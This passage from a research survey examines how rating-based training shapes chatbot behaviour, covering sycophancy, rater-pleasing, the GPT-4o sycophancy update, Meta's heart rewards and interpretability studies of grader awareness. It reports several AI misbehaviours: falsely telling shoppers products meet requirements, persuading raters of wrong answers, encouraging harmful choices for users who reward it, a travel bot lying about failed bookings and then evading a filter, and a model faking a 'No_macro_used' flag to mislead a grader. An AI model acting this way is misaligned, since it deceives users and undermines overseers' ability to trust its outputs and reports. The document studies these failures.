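The method was better at teaching models what to ask than when to ask. When the Llama 2 version could either ask or answer, its choices matched human labels of which questions were ambiguous 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for random choice. It did somewhat better at recognising when its direct answer would be correct.

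Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, extended the idea to longer conversations and tested the result on real people. Their reward for a reply $m$ is the average value of the conversations that might follow it:

$$\mathrm{MR}(m \mid h, g) = \mathbb{E}_{f}\left[R^*(h, m, f \mid g)\right]$$

Here $h$ is the conversation so far, $g$ is what the user is trying to achieve, and $f$ is a possible continuation. $\mathbb{E}_f$ is the average over continuations, which the researchers generated by having GPT-4o-mini play the user. $R^*$ scores the whole conversation by adding a measure of task success to a language model's rating of how engaging the conversation was, then subtracting a penalty for length.

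In one example from Wu and colleagues, a user asks for a function that splits a text file into words. One reply supplies complete code, but also converts everything to lower case and deletes common words, which the user hadn't requested. The other first asks about the user's preferences. A language model judging helpfulness on that single turn rates the complete code higher. When Wu and colleagues look two or three turns ahead, the question scores much higher, because the complete code turns out to be wrong and the question leads to a correct program.

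The helpfulness judge was an outside reader, but that may not explain its mistake, since a user seeing the complete code for the first time might well have liked it too.

Starting from Llama-3.1-8B, Wu and colleagues report an average improvement of 18.5% over the best untrained alternative, usually the same model instructed to ask questions. The absolute gains were modest, with the share of maths problems solved rising from 12.5% to 16.5% and the share of working programs from 11% to 13%. In a separate comparison on document editing, rewards that accounted for later turns gave better results than rewards for the immediate reply.

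They then had 201 paid workers each write a document with one of three assistants over at least eight turns. Satisfaction was 17.6% higher with the trained model than with the original, and the work took 10.4% less time. As the conversations went on, ratings of the original model fell and ratings of the trained model rose. The workers were rating their own conversations, so the evidence of a benefit doesn't come only from outside judges.

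The user study didn't include a model trained on immediate rewards, though. People liked the trained model better than the untrained one, but the study doesn't show how much of that preference came from the forward-looking rewards. The only direct comparison of the two kinds of reward used simulated users.

The training also produced needless clarifying questions. On a separate test set, the trained model asked for clarification on 53% of ambiguous questions, up from 16% before training, but it also failed to answer 28% of clear ones directly, up from 10%. One worker complained that the assistant asked for information the worker had already given, so a reward for later success doesn't guarantee that a model will pay attention to what the user has said.

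### Ratings given after the outcome

Looking a few turns ahead still leaves out what happens when the user acts on the advice. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, compared ratings from just after a conversation with ratings from after the outcome. (The name stands for reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation.)

In their main test, a chatbot helps a shopper choose among three products. The chatbot can see each product's features, and the shopper can't. The shopper has a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and asks about it before deciding. Liang and colleagues scored the outcome as

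$$U = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the shopper buys nothing} \\ -1 & \text{if the purchase fails the requirement} \\ \dfrac{\text{lowest suitable price}}{\text{price paid}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A shopper who buys a suitable television for $1,000 when another suitable one costs $800 gets 0.8.

A larger language model played the shopper and compared the chatbots' service. When it judged right after the conversation, training raised satisfaction but $U$ fell below zero. The chatbot had learned to claim that products met requirements when they didn't. When it judged after learning whether the purchase had met the requirement, training raised both satisfaction and $U$.

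A chatbot's reply can change what the shopper believes about a television, but not the television itself. A rating based on the shopper's expectations therefore rewards the chatbot for raising them, unlike a rating based on the product. For the same reason, Liang and colleagues argue that even an imperfect simulation of the outcome can help, as long as the chatbot's claims don't influence the simulation.

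They then tested the two trained chatbots on 200 people, half with each. The participants also rated their satisfaction twice.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average $U$ | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, from returned purchases | 64% | 23% |

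People rated the two chatbots about equally before they knew the outcome, so a developer who collected only those ratings would have had no reason to prefer the honest one.

The rater in this experiment was the shopper, with the shopper's own requirement, and immediate ratings still rewarded false claims. A mismatch between raters and users therefore didn't cause this result, and replacing third-party raters with users wouldn't have prevented it. The result fits what Lang and colleagues call deceptive inflation.

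The setting made it easy to deceive participants and to judge the chatbot's advice in hindsight. Participants chose their questions from a short menu, the chatbot's replies came from a prepared set, and each purchase had one clear test of success. Much of the advice people seek from chatbots has no such test, or has one only years later. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that longer chains of consequences would need a more elaborate simulation.

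*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that preference training on a shopping task raised the share of replies with a perfect rating to more than 80%. Four kinds of misleading language also became more common: empty rhetoric, vague qualifiers, unverified claims and paltering (using true statements to create a false impression).

### Wrong answers that convince raters

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) provides the best-known evidence that training can make models persuasive to raters without making them more accurate. Other researchers have since found serious problems with it.

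Wen and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models on two tasks. In one, the model answered a question about a long passage and argued for its answer. In the other, it wrote a program. People then had three minutes to judge whether an answer was correct and ten minutes to judge a program. The researchers had the right answers, so they could count how often people accepted a wrong one.

Training hardly changed accuracy, but it raised evaluators' approval by 6 to 14 percentage points. The share of wrong outputs that they accepted rose much more. For questions about passages, it went from 41% to 65% with a reward model built for the task, and from 47% to 70% with one built from Chatbot Arena votes. For programs, it went from 30% to 48%. The evaluators spent at least as long on the trained models' outputs, so they hadn't become careless.

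The trained models' arguments were more consistent and included more believable invented evidence. Their programs were harder to read but often passed the few tests that evaluators wrote. In one example, a program passed all of its evaluator's tests but only 27% of the benchmark's tests. As a control, Wen and colleagues trained models on true correctness. Those models became more accurate, and their wrong outputs misled people far less often.

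Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reviewed the original paper's code and found major bugs. They argue that the bugs made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit, and may account for much of the effect. They fixed and reran one of the experiments and found no evidence for the original claims. In the version posted on LessWrong, they add that their evidence is not comprehensive because they reran only one setting.

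Wen and colleagues measured which answers people accepted and found that they accepted more wrong ones from the trained models, but it is unclear whether normal preference training would produce such models. Until someone reruns the other settings with the bugs fixed, the percentages are best treated as an illustration of what a badly flawed reward can do.

Even without the bugs, the programming experiment would be only indirect evidence about human raters, because no person supplied its training reward. The model earned a point for passing the two easiest tests for each problem. Wen and colleagues chose this reward to imitate their evaluators, who relied on simple tests. It correlated with the evaluators' judgments at 0.59, almost as strongly as two evaluators' judgments correlated with each other.

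The original findings also would not have shown whether the model was writing for the rater or the user, because a user with three minutes and no answer key would probably have accepted the same wrong answers. To show that a model favours the rater over the user, an experiment has to find something in its replies that pleases the rater but that the user would notice and dislike, such as an explanation of a novel the user has just discussed.

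### Changing only who is judging

The way to test whether a model writes for an imagined rater is to change only who it is told will judge its reply. *AI Knows When It's Being Watched* (2026) comes closest to this test. It compares what models write when their instructions mention human evaluators, automated auditors, an academic audience, or no monitoring.

Models used the most varied vocabulary when people were evaluating them. Their vocabulary was less varied with automated auditors and with no monitoring, and least varied with the academic audience. The paper compares this order to Bell's ranking of listeners, but the resemblance is loose because Bell's ranking doesn't depend on whether a listener is evaluating the speaker.

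The finding suggests that a model's wording isn't completely fixed by habit and can change when an evaluator is mentioned. But varied vocabulary isn't one of the signs of writing for the rater. Elaboration is a more relevant measure, and the models elaborated most for the academic audience, which wasn't evaluating them. An explicit statement about monitoring may also work like the phrase "never been abroad", by prompting the style of text that usually follows such words.

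*Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) also comes close to testing whom models adapt their replies to. It compared seven models' independent judgments of posts with their replies to the people who wrote them. The models included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and some of the posts came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. When replying to the writer, models moved towards agreement or avoided taking a position, so they evidently had a less flattering judgment available that they didn't give the user.

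Here the models adapted their replies towards the user's approval, so a model that explains too much for an outside rater may also flatter the user too much. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of who reads the reply, because judging a post and answering its writer are different tasks.

None of these experiments varies what the judge knows while keeping the user and the task fixed. Researchers could do this by running the earlier *Unsong* test on two conversations, one with a user who has clearly read the novel and one with a user who clearly hasn't. In each, they would add a single sentence saying who will score the reply: the user, an outsider who has read the novel, or an outsider who hasn't. If the model is writing for its user, it should explain the novel only to the one who hasn't read it, whatever the added sentence says.

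The experiment would also need a version that mentions someone who hasn't read the novel and will never see the reply. If Horton and Gerrig's account of human memory also applies to models, mentioning such a person could be enough to make a model add an explanation. Only a larger effect in the version with the judge would suggest that the model was adapting its reply to the judge.

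## What happens when users themselves do the rating

If third-party raters misjudge what users need, the obvious remedy is to let users rate the replies they receive. A user who has just discussed *Unsong* can mark down a needless explanation of it. These ratings cost a developer nothing, and a popular chatbot can collect a huge number of them. In April 2025, OpenAI said that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues for using such ratings with Meta's chatbot, on the grounds that paid annotators follow guidelines written by researchers and may not care about the same things as everyday users.

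The main risk is sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering the user at the cost of accuracy or useful criticism. Users can reward it without wanting to be misled. Some enjoy having their views confirmed. Others hold a false belief and prefer a reply that repeats it to one that corrects it, because the first looks more accurate to them. Training on these users' approval makes agreement more common.

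What users approve of immediately can differ from what they endorse later, and both can differ from what benefits them. Suppose someone shows a chatbot a grant application with a serious mistake in the budget. If the chatbot praises the application, the user may give it an immediate thumbs-up. If the funder then rejects the application and points out the mistake, the user will probably wish the chatbot had done so first. But if the funder gives no reason, the user may still endorse the praise, even though it led to the rejection. In Liang and colleagues' shopping experiment, later ratings tracked benefit fairly well because every shopper found out whether the product met a clear requirement.

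### An accurate version that users liked less

*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini that differed only in their standing instructions. The default version had none. The objective version was told to put accuracy first, point out flaws, and keep its position unless the user gave a good reason to change it. The mildly sycophantic version was told to affirm the user's view before gently raising any concern, and the strongly sycophantic version was told never to say that the user was wrong.

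Naveed and Fain first ran all four through automated tests. In one, the model answered a factual question, and a simulated user then repeatedly argued for a different answer. In another, the model was given each side of the same personal dispute and could tell both people they were not at fault. The table shows these results and some from the studies with people.

| Measure | Objective | Default | Mildly sycophantic | Strongly sycophantic |
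|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers after pressure | 81.9% | 59.6% | 44.7% | 8.7% |
| Told both sides they were not at fault | 19.4% | 24.6% | 40.7% | 62.7% |
| Discussions that lowered the user's confidence | 13.9% | 3.6% | 7.0% | 9.7% |
| Average gain in email score (0 to 5 scale) | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.24 |

On a knowledge test without any pressure, all four versions scored between 53% and 55%, so the instructions had changed how firmly the model kept to its answers and not its knowledge. The gap between the two extremes partly reflects their instructions, since one version was told to hold its position and the other to back down. The default version's score is more informative because it had no instruction to back down. Its feedback on people's work was also easily swayed. When a user said they really liked a piece of work, the feedback became more positive in 94.7% of the comparisons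 that showed a difference, compared with 65.2% for the objective version.

Two hundred people then discussed three policy questions, each with one version of the model. The topics were content moderation on social media, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics. After each discussion, they rated the model on five-point scales. The objective version averaged 3.66 for respect, compared with 4.47 for the strongly sycophantic version. It averaged 3.76 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, compared with 4.41 and 4.26 for the default version. After statistical adjustment, the objective version scored below all three others on respect and satisfaction, and below the default version on trust.

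The sycophantic versions did not beat the default version on any of these ratings. Naveed and Fain suggest that the default version was already sycophantic enough to get most of the benefit. An average of 4.41 out of 5 also left little room for improvement. From these ratings alone, a developer would have had no reason to prefer the default version to one that gave up nearly all its correct answers under pressure.

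Participants changed their opinion in about 37% of discussions, with no clear difference between versions. They were more likely to lose confidence after talking to the objective version than after talking to the default one. On a contested question, that could be a benefit if they had been overconfident, but the study could not measure whether they had been.

In a separate study, 198 people wrote two emails, one about a wrong delivery and one about noisy neighbours. They asked one version of the model for feedback at least twice and revised the drafts themselves. A newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, graded the drafts without being told which version had commented on them. After adjusting for the quality of the first drafts, Naveed and Fain found that average final scores with the other three versions were within 0.05 points of the average with the default version. The margins of error make a difference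 of more than about 0.2 points unlikely. People who used the objective version added about 15 words to their drafts, compared with 7 to 9 for the others. The tasks may have been too easy to reveal much, as 64% of the writers described their English as advanced.

These results don't show that users prefer wrong answers. The raters had discussed questions of opinion with the model, so they never saw it defend a correct answer to a factual question. The objective version was also instructed to skip unnecessary praise and be brief, so people may have disliked its manner rather than its disagreement. Naveed and Fain acknowledge that they can't separate the two. A version that disagreed just as often but more warmly might have scored as well as the default one.

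Naveed and Fain summarise other research that gives stronger evidence of harm. Cheng and colleagues studied personal conflicts and found that sycophantic replies made people more certain that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. Bo and colleagues found that sycophantic help could keep novices from correcting their misconceptions in a technical task.

### Thumbs and hearts in deployed chatbots

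The GPT-4o update of April 2025 is the best-known case of a sycophantic model being released after its test users had approved of it. OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the thumbs ratings probably amplified the problem. OpenAI's account includes no results for a version without these ratings, so how much they contributed is unknown.

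Before the release, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Its automated evaluations also looked good, but none of those it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI went ahead because of the users' response, and later described this as "the wrong call". It completed the release on a Friday, and by Sunday early use and feedback had made the problem clear.

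The objections came after the approval, but largely from different people, so the case isn't direct evidence that individual users changed their minds. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* reproduces a comment by Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher who had worked on InstructGPT, in which he called it risky to use thumbs-up data at all because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong.

Meta's experiment isolates the effect of user approval better. Users of its chatbot can add a heart to a reply, which Meta calls a love reaction. Han and colleagues trained a reward model on a million replies to predict which ones would get a heart. They then trained three chatbots, keeping the weights for helpfulness and safety fixed at 0.7 and 0.3 and varying only the weight of this prediction.

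| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts from real users | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Each chatbot answered at least a million prompts from randomly assigned users. Only about one reply in a thousand gets a heart, so a 28% increase means about 280 more hearts per million replies. The increases were largest in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The replies became more cheerful, with more exclamation marks, but hardly changed in length.

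The chatbots also began to end conversations for no reason. In one sample, a chatbot replied to a user's greeting by saying it had been nice chatting and wishing them a wonderful day. The chatbot with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye turn after turn when a user typed gibberish. Users often leave a heart as they finish a conversation, and replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to have one. The reward model learned this association, although people may have been thanking the chatbot for the conversation before the goodbye.

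Both chatbots trained on heart reactions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. Most of the missing questions were probably of little value, since Han and colleagues counted closing offers such as "How can I help you further?" as follow-up questions. Users give many of their hearts when they are about to leave and have no use for another question.

Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because they were correlated with later use. New users whose share of hearts on the first day was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. But satisfied people may both leave hearts and return, so this doesn't show that training a chatbot to earn hearts makes people come back. Coming back also doesn't mean that people endorse the chatbot or benefit from it, since people return to things they wish they used less.

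The fall in helpfulness is hard to interpret too. The helpfulness score came from a reward model trained on annotators' choices, so the drop shows that third-party raters would have liked the replies less. If annotators misjudge what users need, some of that loss may not have hurt users. The safety score also fell, and that drop is easier to interpret. The heart predictor sometimes gave proper refusals low scores because users seldom reward a refusal. The predictor was also poor at distinguishing factual replies from false ones.

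### Winning votes with style

Style also seems to win votes on Chatbot Arena, where many visitors may only be testing the models. Meta announced in *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) that an "experimental chat version" of Llama 4 Maverick had scored 1417 there. The downloadable Maverick was a different version. The site's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental one was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

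The leaderboard's operators published more than 2,000 contests involving the experimental version of Llama 4. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), this version gave longer answers with more formatting and frequent emoticons. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel pointed out to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, that the public version later ranked 35th. Zuckerberg replied that it had been "relatively easy" to tune a version that could rank near the top, and that the public version had no such tuning. In The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, Yann LeCun, who was then leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, says that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit", with different models used for different benchmarks.

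Repeated testing could also have raised Meta's best score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) identified 27 private variants that Meta tested on the site before the launch. If 27 equally good models are each scored with some random error, the highest score will on average be about two standard errors too high. Some of the researchers had submitted their own models, and the site's operators, now called Arena, dispute some of the paper's claims.

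Arena's analysis suggests that tone helped answers win. Arena had a language model label the tone of each answer, and found that very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. When it adjusted the ranking for tone, emojis and formatting, the experimental Llama model dropped and the plainer Claude 3.7 rose. This evidence is observational, and cheerful answers may also have been better in other ways. Some visitors had also asked for a particular tone. Very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time, which Arena attributes to requests such as "Roast me".

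Voters who are only testing won't use the answer later, so they may give extra weight to whatever looks good at a glance. But testing alone can't explain the preference for a positive tone, because Meta's users, who weren't there to test anything, also left more hearts on cheerful replies.

### Rating a model's reputation

Chatbot Arena hides the models' names until after the vote, but someone who rates a reply in ChatGPT or Claude knows which product wrote it. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this matters. Each of 162 people was given one of six GPT or Claude models. They first saw a page that described the model accurately, as a better model or as a worse one, and then used the model to recreate an image, write a message about a job and invent funny acronyms.

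Before using the model, people who were told it was better than it was rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7, compared with 4.79 among those who were told it was worse. The gap narrowed with use but didn't close. The quality of what people produced, as scored by GPT-5, depended on the model they actually used, and the description had no detectable effect on it.

Morabito and colleagues also looked at how much people's ratings changed between the start and the end. They could predict these changes from whether the model had met expectations and from how much more capable people felt after working with it, but not from the quality of the work. They conclude that user ratings measure how well expectations were managed at least as much as they measure the model.

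That goes somewhat too far. Someone who expects an excellent model and gets one has no reason to change their rating, so quality could affect ratings without predicting changes in them. The quality scores also correlated with human raters' scores at only about 0.30, and that much noise would have hidden a modest relationship. And saying that a model exceeded your expectations is much the same as raising your rating of it.

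Users' expectations are a bigger problem for comparing products than for training one. When a user chooses between two replies from the same chatbot, the chatbot's reputation adds the same amount to both scores and cancels out. It doesn't cancel out in ratings of single replies, such as thumbs and hearts. A developer that combined these ratings from users with high and low expectations would at least add noise, and could add bias if the two groups asked for different things.

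### Users who reward harmful replies

When users do the rating, the prompt gives a chatbot information about the person who will judge its reply. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied how a model can learn to use this information. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. Most rewarded sensible advice, but some rewarded encouragement.

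Even when only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the model learned to recognise them from background information about each user. It encouraged them and gave everyone else appropriate advice. Other differences between the groups were enough for the model to tell them apart, even when the background did not call these users gullible.

A small minority can have this effect because the formula for the best possible chatbot gives the best probabilities for each prompt $x$ separately, regardless of how many people send such prompts. If a prompt reveals that its author rewards encouragement, the best-scoring reply is encouragement, whether such users make up 2% of the total or half. The chatbot may learn this more slowly if such users are rare. A learned habit of responding to these cues would be enough, and the chatbot wouldn't need to represent a rater.

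Averages can easily miss such behaviour. The model trained with 2% such users scored the same as the original model on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, and a trial that reported only overall satisfaction would probably have shown no problem either.

Another setting shows that later ratings are not always safer. Simulated users were unsure about doing something harmful for the first time, such as smoking, and gave their ratings after they had decided. Williams and colleagues designed the simulation so that users who went ahead enjoyed the experience and gave higher ratings. The model learned to leave out the risks and push users to go ahead. These users endorsed the advice afterwards, even though it was bad for them. Williams and colleagues concede that this setting is unrealistic.

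All the users in these experiments were simulated, and the researchers chose their reactions. The results show what training can produce if a few users react this way, and similar behaviour appeared in Google's Gemma 2 models. They don't show how many real users react this way, or whether a commercial developer's other safeguards would prevent the behaviour.

### Outsiders as a check on flattery

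These failures are a reason to keep some third-party raters. A stranger gains nothing from hearing that someone else's business plan is brilliant, and may not share the false belief that a reply confirms. Williams and colleagues add that a model usually has no information about the annotator who will judge it, so it can learn tricks that work on annotators in general but can't adapt them to one person's weaknesses. They make an exception for annotators who chat with the model themselves, as Anthropic's early workers did, because those conversations contain information about the rater.

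Before the GPT-4o release, OpenAI's expert testers noticed something wrong that ordinary users had not. Unlike typical third-party raters, the testers had talked to the model themselves, but they were judging it against OpenAI's standards rather than seeking help with their own problems.

Williams and colleagues tested an outside check by having another model, GPT-4o-mini, read the conversations and remove harmful ones from the training data. This often reduced the harm, but in one setting the model learned to evade it. A chatbot that was supposed to book travel kept getting an error from its booking tool, and had learned to tell users that the booking had succeeded. With the check in place, it stopped making this false claim and instead discouraged users from booking at all, for example by raising doubts about the weather, which an outside reader could easily mistake for ordinary advice.

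Third-party raters are also open to flattery that isn't aimed at anyone in particular. A cheerful tone, neat headings and a thorough-looking answer can please any reader, as length did in Broukhim and colleagues' study. Voters on Chatbot Arena often have little at stake in the answer. When Arena adjusted for length and formatting, GPT-4o-mini fell below most of the leading models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose substantially. Third-party raters are therefore likely to be a better check on praise for the user's ideas than on attractive presentation. They may also be a poor check on agreement if they share the user's opinions, as many would on a political question.

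Developers can use both kinds of rater, but the result depends on how they combine the ratings. Meta added predicted hearts to its training as a separately weighted goal, so a gain in hearts could make up for a loss in helpfulness. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding hearts only when a reply's helpfulness score is already high. A friendly goodbye would then earn credit at the natural end of a conversation but not in answer to a greeting. But annotators' choices would still determine what counts as helpful. If annotators liked explanations of obscure novels, a reply without one might never score high enough for the user's opinion to count.

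## Evidence from inside models that they represent a grader

A chatbot's replies seldom reveal whether it is following a learned habit or imagining a rater. In 2026, researchers published two kinds of more direct evidence. Anthropic read and altered the activity inside its models to look for signs that they took account of a grader. OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, changed what models believed about their graders and measured the effect on the models' behaviour. Nearly all of this work concerns coding tasks with automated graders, so it is only indirect evidence about whether chatbots take account of people who rate conversations.

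### Translating a model's activity into words

While a language model processes text, it computes a long list of numbers for each token (a word or part of a word). These numbers, the model's activations, contain what it has worked out so far, but people can't read them. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a translator made from two copies of the same model. A verbaliser turns an activation into a short description in English, and a reconstructor tries to recover the original numbers from the description alone. Training adjusts both to make the average error small:

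$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert h - \hat{h}(z) \rVert^2\right]$$

Here $h$ is the activation, $z$ is the description, $\hat{h}(z)$ is the reconstruction, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over many activations. A reconstructor that always output the average activation would explain none of the variation, while the finished translators explained 60% to 80% of it.

The formula doesn't require a description to be true. The researchers began by training the verbaliser to summarise text, which helps to keep its output readable, but it still invents details. Given a passage about Korean historical records, it named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Broad themes were right more often than details, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. These checks covered only claims about the passage, which a judge can compare with the text. A judge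 can't use the passage to check a claim that the model suspects a grader is present, so that claim needs support from other methods.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes a programming task that the model had to complete without using macros, a kind of coding shortcut. The model used one anyway and put a line at the top of its program that set a variable called "No_macro_used" to true. The translated activations referred to a grader and described the variable as a way to mislead it, although the model's written output didn't mention a grader.

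Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether a representation of reward affects what a model does. They asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) contained a line of code that rewarded even ones. Opus almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. Without that line, it always gave an odd number.

The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the translated description of the activation at the end of that line. They ran the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two outputs to the model's activations at that single point. Odd answers became much more common, and a random change to the activations had less effect. The edit only reversed the meaning of the reward, so it probably worked by changing how the model represented the reward, not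 by promoting odd numbers directly.

This is good evidence that a representation of reward can influence an answer. But the prompt stated the rule, so the model didn't have to infer a grader, and it may have treated the rule as an instruction from the developer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also describe Opus's behaviour on this prompt as brittle.

### Grader awareness during Claude's training

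The most detailed study of grader awareness is in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic noticed that during training the model sometimes seemed aware of how it would be graded. To investigate, it sorted its coding exercises by how easily a model could earn extra reward by exploiting a language-model grader.

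Anthropic translated the activations at 50 random tokens of the model's own text in each transcript into descriptions, and a judging model checked these for grader awareness. Claude then read any suspicious descriptions alongside the nearby text and a summary of the exercise, and decided whether the transcript showed grader awareness. Awareness was "nominal" if the model only registered that a grader existed, and "exploitative" if it was considering how its actions would look to the grader.

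The extra check matters because 50 translations give many chances for error. If each had an independent 1% chance of mentioning a grader by mistake, about 40% of transcripts would contain at least one such mistake. Comparing exercises also helps, because the translator should make mistakes in all of them. Anthropic found that both kinds of awareness were much more common in the exercises that were easier to exploit, and that exploitative awareness rarely occurred in the others. However, the final judge could see which exercise each transcript came from, and this could have made it more likely to find a grader in some exercises than in others.

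Anthropic therefore also used probes, which don't depend on the translator or the judge. To build one, it had the model read "The Assistant is writing code:" and a longer version which added, for example, that a language model would grade the code's style. The difference between the activations at the end of the two sentences gives a direction, $v$, that should correspond to being graded. The probe's score for any other activation $h$ is

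$$s = \frac{(h - \bar{h}) \cdot v}{\lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

where $\bar{h}$ is the average of all the activations collected. The score is 1 if $h$ differs from the average in exactly the direction $v$, 0 if the two are unrelated, and −1 if they are opposite. Scores were higher in the exploitable exercises and, among those, higher in the transcripts that the judge had marked as grader-aware. The probes and the translator therefore broadly agree. Anthropic also tried sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into simpler concepts, but couldn't measure grader awareness with them. It suspects that the idea of a grader is too complex for the concepts it had available, or that its way of interpreting them was inadequate.

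Grader awareness rose during training, mainly in the exploitable exercises. Nominal awareness rose more than exploitative awareness. In its written reasoning, the model also referred more often to guidelines that weren't in the task, as it might if it were guessing at a grader's rubric. These references were far rarer than the signs of grader awareness in its activations, so someone reading only its reasoning would have missed most cases.

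### Suppressing awareness of the grader

Anthropic next weakened the model's representation of a grader to see whether this changed its behaviour. It built three directions from sentences in which the model writes code that someone will grade, exploits a language-model judge, or uses a style that exploits one. It then pushed the model's activations away from each direction in turn, gently enough to barely reduce output quality. For comparison, it did the same with a direction built from two sentences about a train arriving at and leaving a station.

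Suppressing grader awareness changed how the model wrote to users. The model less often flagged minor decisions as judgment calls, praised its own conduct, or declared that it had followed the user's instructions. The code itself changed little, but the model's reward on these exercises fell, most of all when the suppressed direction was the one for a style that exploits a judge.

This experiment is the best evidence so far that a model's remarks about its own conduct, one of the signs of writing for the rater, can depend on a representation of a grader. That representation counts as an imagined rater because it influenced what the model wrote to users. It may be crude, though, since any hint of grading might trigger the same three habits without the model estimating what this particular grader wants. Removing the hint would remove the habits whether or not the model made such an estimate.

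The directions may also contain more than the idea of a grader. A direction built from "a style that explicitly exploits an LLM judge" could include the style itself, so pushing away from it might suppress that style directly. This objection applies less to the direction for code that someone will grade, because the sentence used to build it doesn't mention style. Reward fell most when pushing away from the style direction, as expected under either explanation.

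Anthropic ran these analyses on a different version of the model from the one it released, and warns that results for the released model could differ significantly. It studied only coding, and it suppressed grader awareness only in the exploitable exercises. It found little grader awareness in the model during coding sessions with its own staff.

In a further test, Anthropic rewrote the users' messages in training prompts to be more realistic and added parts of the software that surrounds the model when people use it. The three habits became less common and reward fell, but grader awareness fell only modestly. Something else about training prompts must therefore also bring out the habits. Perhaps the model learned to write in a certain way whenever a prompt looks like an exercise.

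Anthropic describes the effects as mostly superficial, and says the habits aren't obviously desirable even though graders encourage them. It saw no egregious increase in misaligned behaviour when it suppressed grader awareness. An unnecessary "I followed your instructions exactly" does a user little harm.

### Reasoning about graders in writing

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. In a March 2026 post, *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, OpenAI searched this reasoning for passages about how someone would grade, reward or monitor the model, when the task hadn't raised the subject. The post calls such reasoning metagaming, a term from tabletop games for choosing a move using knowledge from outside the game. In one test, a model wrote that "we only care about grade for this conversation".

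OpenAI tracked its reasoning model o3 during part of the training that taught it skills, before any safety training. Metagaming became more common on both safety tests and hard engineering tasks. The narrower suspicion that a task was testing the model's alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend, rose from 2% to 20.6% of samples on the safety tests but stayed at zero on the engineering tasks. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase in metagaming, which also rose on a test where reasoning length hardly changed.

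Later safety training reduced metagaming only from 62.1% of samples to 58.3% on an impossible coding task, but from 54.9% to 2.7% on another test. OpenAI doesn't yet know whether the larger fall means that the model stopped thinking about graders or only stopped writing about them. Anthropic's results make the second possibility plausible, since most of the grader awareness it found did not appear in the text.

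Metagaming is rare in everyday use. OpenAI confirmed it in about 0.03% of ChatGPT's turns in a sample of real traffic, and in about 0.01% of conversations in its staff's use of Codex, a coding tool. The two rates can't be compared, because the models differ and a conversation can have many turns. Both include only cases that a reviewer confirmed in written reasoning, so they are better read as a minimum than as an estimate of how often models take account of a grader.

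What counts as metagaming also depends on what the task's author intended. One examiner may expect candidates to think about how a question will be marked, while another may consider this a distraction from the subject. A model has to infer that intention from the prompt alone, so some of what OpenAI counted as metagaming may have been a reasonable attempt to understand an unclear task. A model that reasons about a grader may also still do what the user asked.

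### Teaching two copies opposite beliefs

Researchers have to change what a grader rewards to find out whether a model follows it. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) did this for OpenAI and Apollo Research in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They measured reward-seeking, meaning how much a model's behaviour changes with what it believes its grader rewards.

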